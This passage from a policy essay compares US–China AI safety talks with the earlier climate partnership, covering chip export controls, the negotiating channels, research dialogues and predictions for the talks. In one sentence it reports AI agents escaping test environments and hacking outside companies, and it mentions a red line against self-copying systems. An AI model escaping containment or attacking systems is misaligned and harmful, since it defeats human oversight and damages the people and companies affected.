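Trade restrictions were a problem for cooperation on both climate and AI. The American solar duties made Chinese panels more expensive for American buyers, but the chip controls are meant to slow Chinese AI itself. As some Chinese commentators had predicted, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The changes included tighter controls on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

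The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive groups but said the two sides were staying in touch about the summit, China News Service (2026) reported. China has been building its own group and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times. This rivalry resembles the one between the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which did not stop the climate talks. The new chip controls did not stop the Shenzhen meeting either, so there is some early evidence that the talks are insulated from these disputes.

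That insulation may not last, because the first AI session took place inside the trade talks. Kimmel recommends handling export controls in the economic channels rather than the safety dialogue, but so far both have shared a channel. Stern and Xie had their own working group and no authority over tariffs, whereas Bessent deals with both tariffs and AI and could offer a concession on one to get something on the other. This makes spillover easier than it was for climate, but it also makes a trade dispute more likely to end the AI talks.

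Both sets of talks have relied heavily on presidents, but the AI talks have fared better under Trump. He ended the climate cooperation of both Obama and Biden, yet 16 months after returning to office he resumed the AI talks that Biden had begun, even though he had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back. AI talks with China apparently do not divide the American parties the way climate talks do, at least while they commit neither country to much.

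In 2014 and 2015 the Paris conference gave the two governments a deadline for settling their differences. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue in August 2025, but neither requires governments to finish a treaty by a set date, and Trump opposes global rules. Presidential meetings have been the only real deadlines for the AI talks. The next is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

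The AI talks also lack a pair of negotiators like Stern and Xie, who had known each other for five years when they began working on joint targets. Chhabra, who co-led the American team in Geneva, left government when Biden did, and the Treasury has since taken over the American side of the talks.

### Are research contacts sturdier than diplomacy?

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus essay that was a runner-up in a 2026 contest, Yaqi Li argued that climate cooperation had depended on presidents and shrank when Trump withdrew his support. Li, who had recently finished a master's degree in Singapore, thought AI had an advantage because its research contacts had never relied on presidents, and so grew stronger while official cooperation on AI collapsed.

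Li gives good evidence that the contacts survived. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019, funded by private foundations. By the time of the essay it had met twelve times, through the pandemic, the Taiwan crisis of 2022 and two changes of president. It also produced a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading researchers five times since October 2023. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human control.

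But Li compares unofficial contacts on AI with official diplomacy on climate. Unofficial climate contacts lasted too. California kept its agreements with China through Trump's first term, and universities went on working with Chinese partners. Official AI talks were at least as fragile as official climate talks, since they stopped for two years after a single round. The difference Li noticed probably comes from whether the contact is official, and has little to do with whether the subject is climate or AI.

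Li gives three reasons for the contacts' resilience. The technical risks threaten both countries, no established international body assesses them, and many of the people involved have worked together for years. Climate change also threatens both countries, but that did not protect the official talks. The lack of an international body explains why the research is useful, but researchers on a useful project can still lose their funding or visas. The personal networks are the most convincing reason, because Kerry and Xie also kept talking when their governments were not.

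Unofficial contacts, like California's climate work, can survive a crisis without helping to calm it. They may last mainly because so little depends on them. Li similarly concedes that the most substantial cooperation on AI takes place where it has "the least direct policy influence".

The claim that the meetings never relied on presidents is also truer of the American participants than of the Chinese. As Li notes, China's main AI safety network includes institutes with direct government ties, so Xi could probably end Chinese participation within days. American participation could also end, since the Clean Energy Research Center closed under Biden and AI research is more sensitive than research on efficient buildings.

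Before the May 2026 summit, Li observed that no official framework for AI had followed Trump and Xi's October 2025 meeting, and that none might during Trump's presidency. Within months the two presidents had agreed on one. Their agreement shows that official talks still needed the presidents, but it doesn't refute Li, who wanted researchers to prepare the ground for when politics changed.

It is unclear whether the researchers' work contributed to the official talks. Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings, and two days before the presidents' main meeting in Beijing, Xiao recommended a way for the governments to tell each other about AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to set one up. The negotiators may have got the idea from the unofficial meetings. But hotlines are an old remedy, and by then AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked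 outside companies, which was reason enough to want one. An official text that uses the glossary's definitions would be better evidence of the researchers' influence, especially since the negotiators still have to define a major risk.

### What the climate record predicts

If the AI talks follow the same course as the climate partnership, four things should happen, and outsiders would notice if any of them did not.

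| Prediction | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|
| New AI agreements will come at or just before presidential meetings, on matters where both sides already want the result | Officials agree on something substantial, such as binding rules for reporting incidents, with no summit near |
| The AI talks will not produce agreements in other fields | Negotiators in another field, such as notice of missile launches, credit the AI talks with making a stalled agreement possible |
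| The talks will continue through ordinary disputes over chips and tariffs | Either government suspends them over such a dispute |
| A serious crisis over Taiwan, or a new American president, will stop them | The two sides keep using the channel during such a crisis, or the next president continues the talks without a long break |

The events of 2026 fit the first prediction so far, although one year is a short record. A failure of the second could be misleading. If Bessent reaches a deal covering both tariffs and AI, the two will appear together because the same officials negotiated both, and only the negotiators' own accounts could show whether trust built on AI made any difference.

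The climate record is most likely to mislead on the third prediction. Climate talks survived the solar dispute partly because solar panels were a small part of what the two governments wanted from each other. But chips are central to AI, and China's delegation spent part of the Geneva round complaining about them.

The most important test of the AI talks would be a dispute over Taiwan. China could easily suspend climate talks during the 2022 dispute because Washington obviously wanted them more than Beijing did. It is less clear which government wants the AI talks more. Xi publicly urges cooperation on safety, while Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Chinese commentators nevertheless describe the talks as an American request. If both governments would lose something by ending the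 AI talks, those talks have a better chance of surviving than the climate talks had.

A working incident channel is also the kind of contact both sides would need most in a crisis. If an AI system disrupted a Taiwanese port or a Chinese power grid while warships were nearby, each government would want to know quickly whether the other had done it on purpose. A climate envoy could never have told them. If a Chinese official answered the phone and the Americans believed the explanation, the channel would have helped to calm a security crisis, as people once hoped climate cooperation would.

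But the precedents for that are poor. In August 2022 China cancelled even its maritime safety meetings with the United States. Kimmel recalls that during the balloon incident of early 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A channel would therefore count against the prediction only if one government used it during a crisis and the other answered, not if it merely stayed open on paper.
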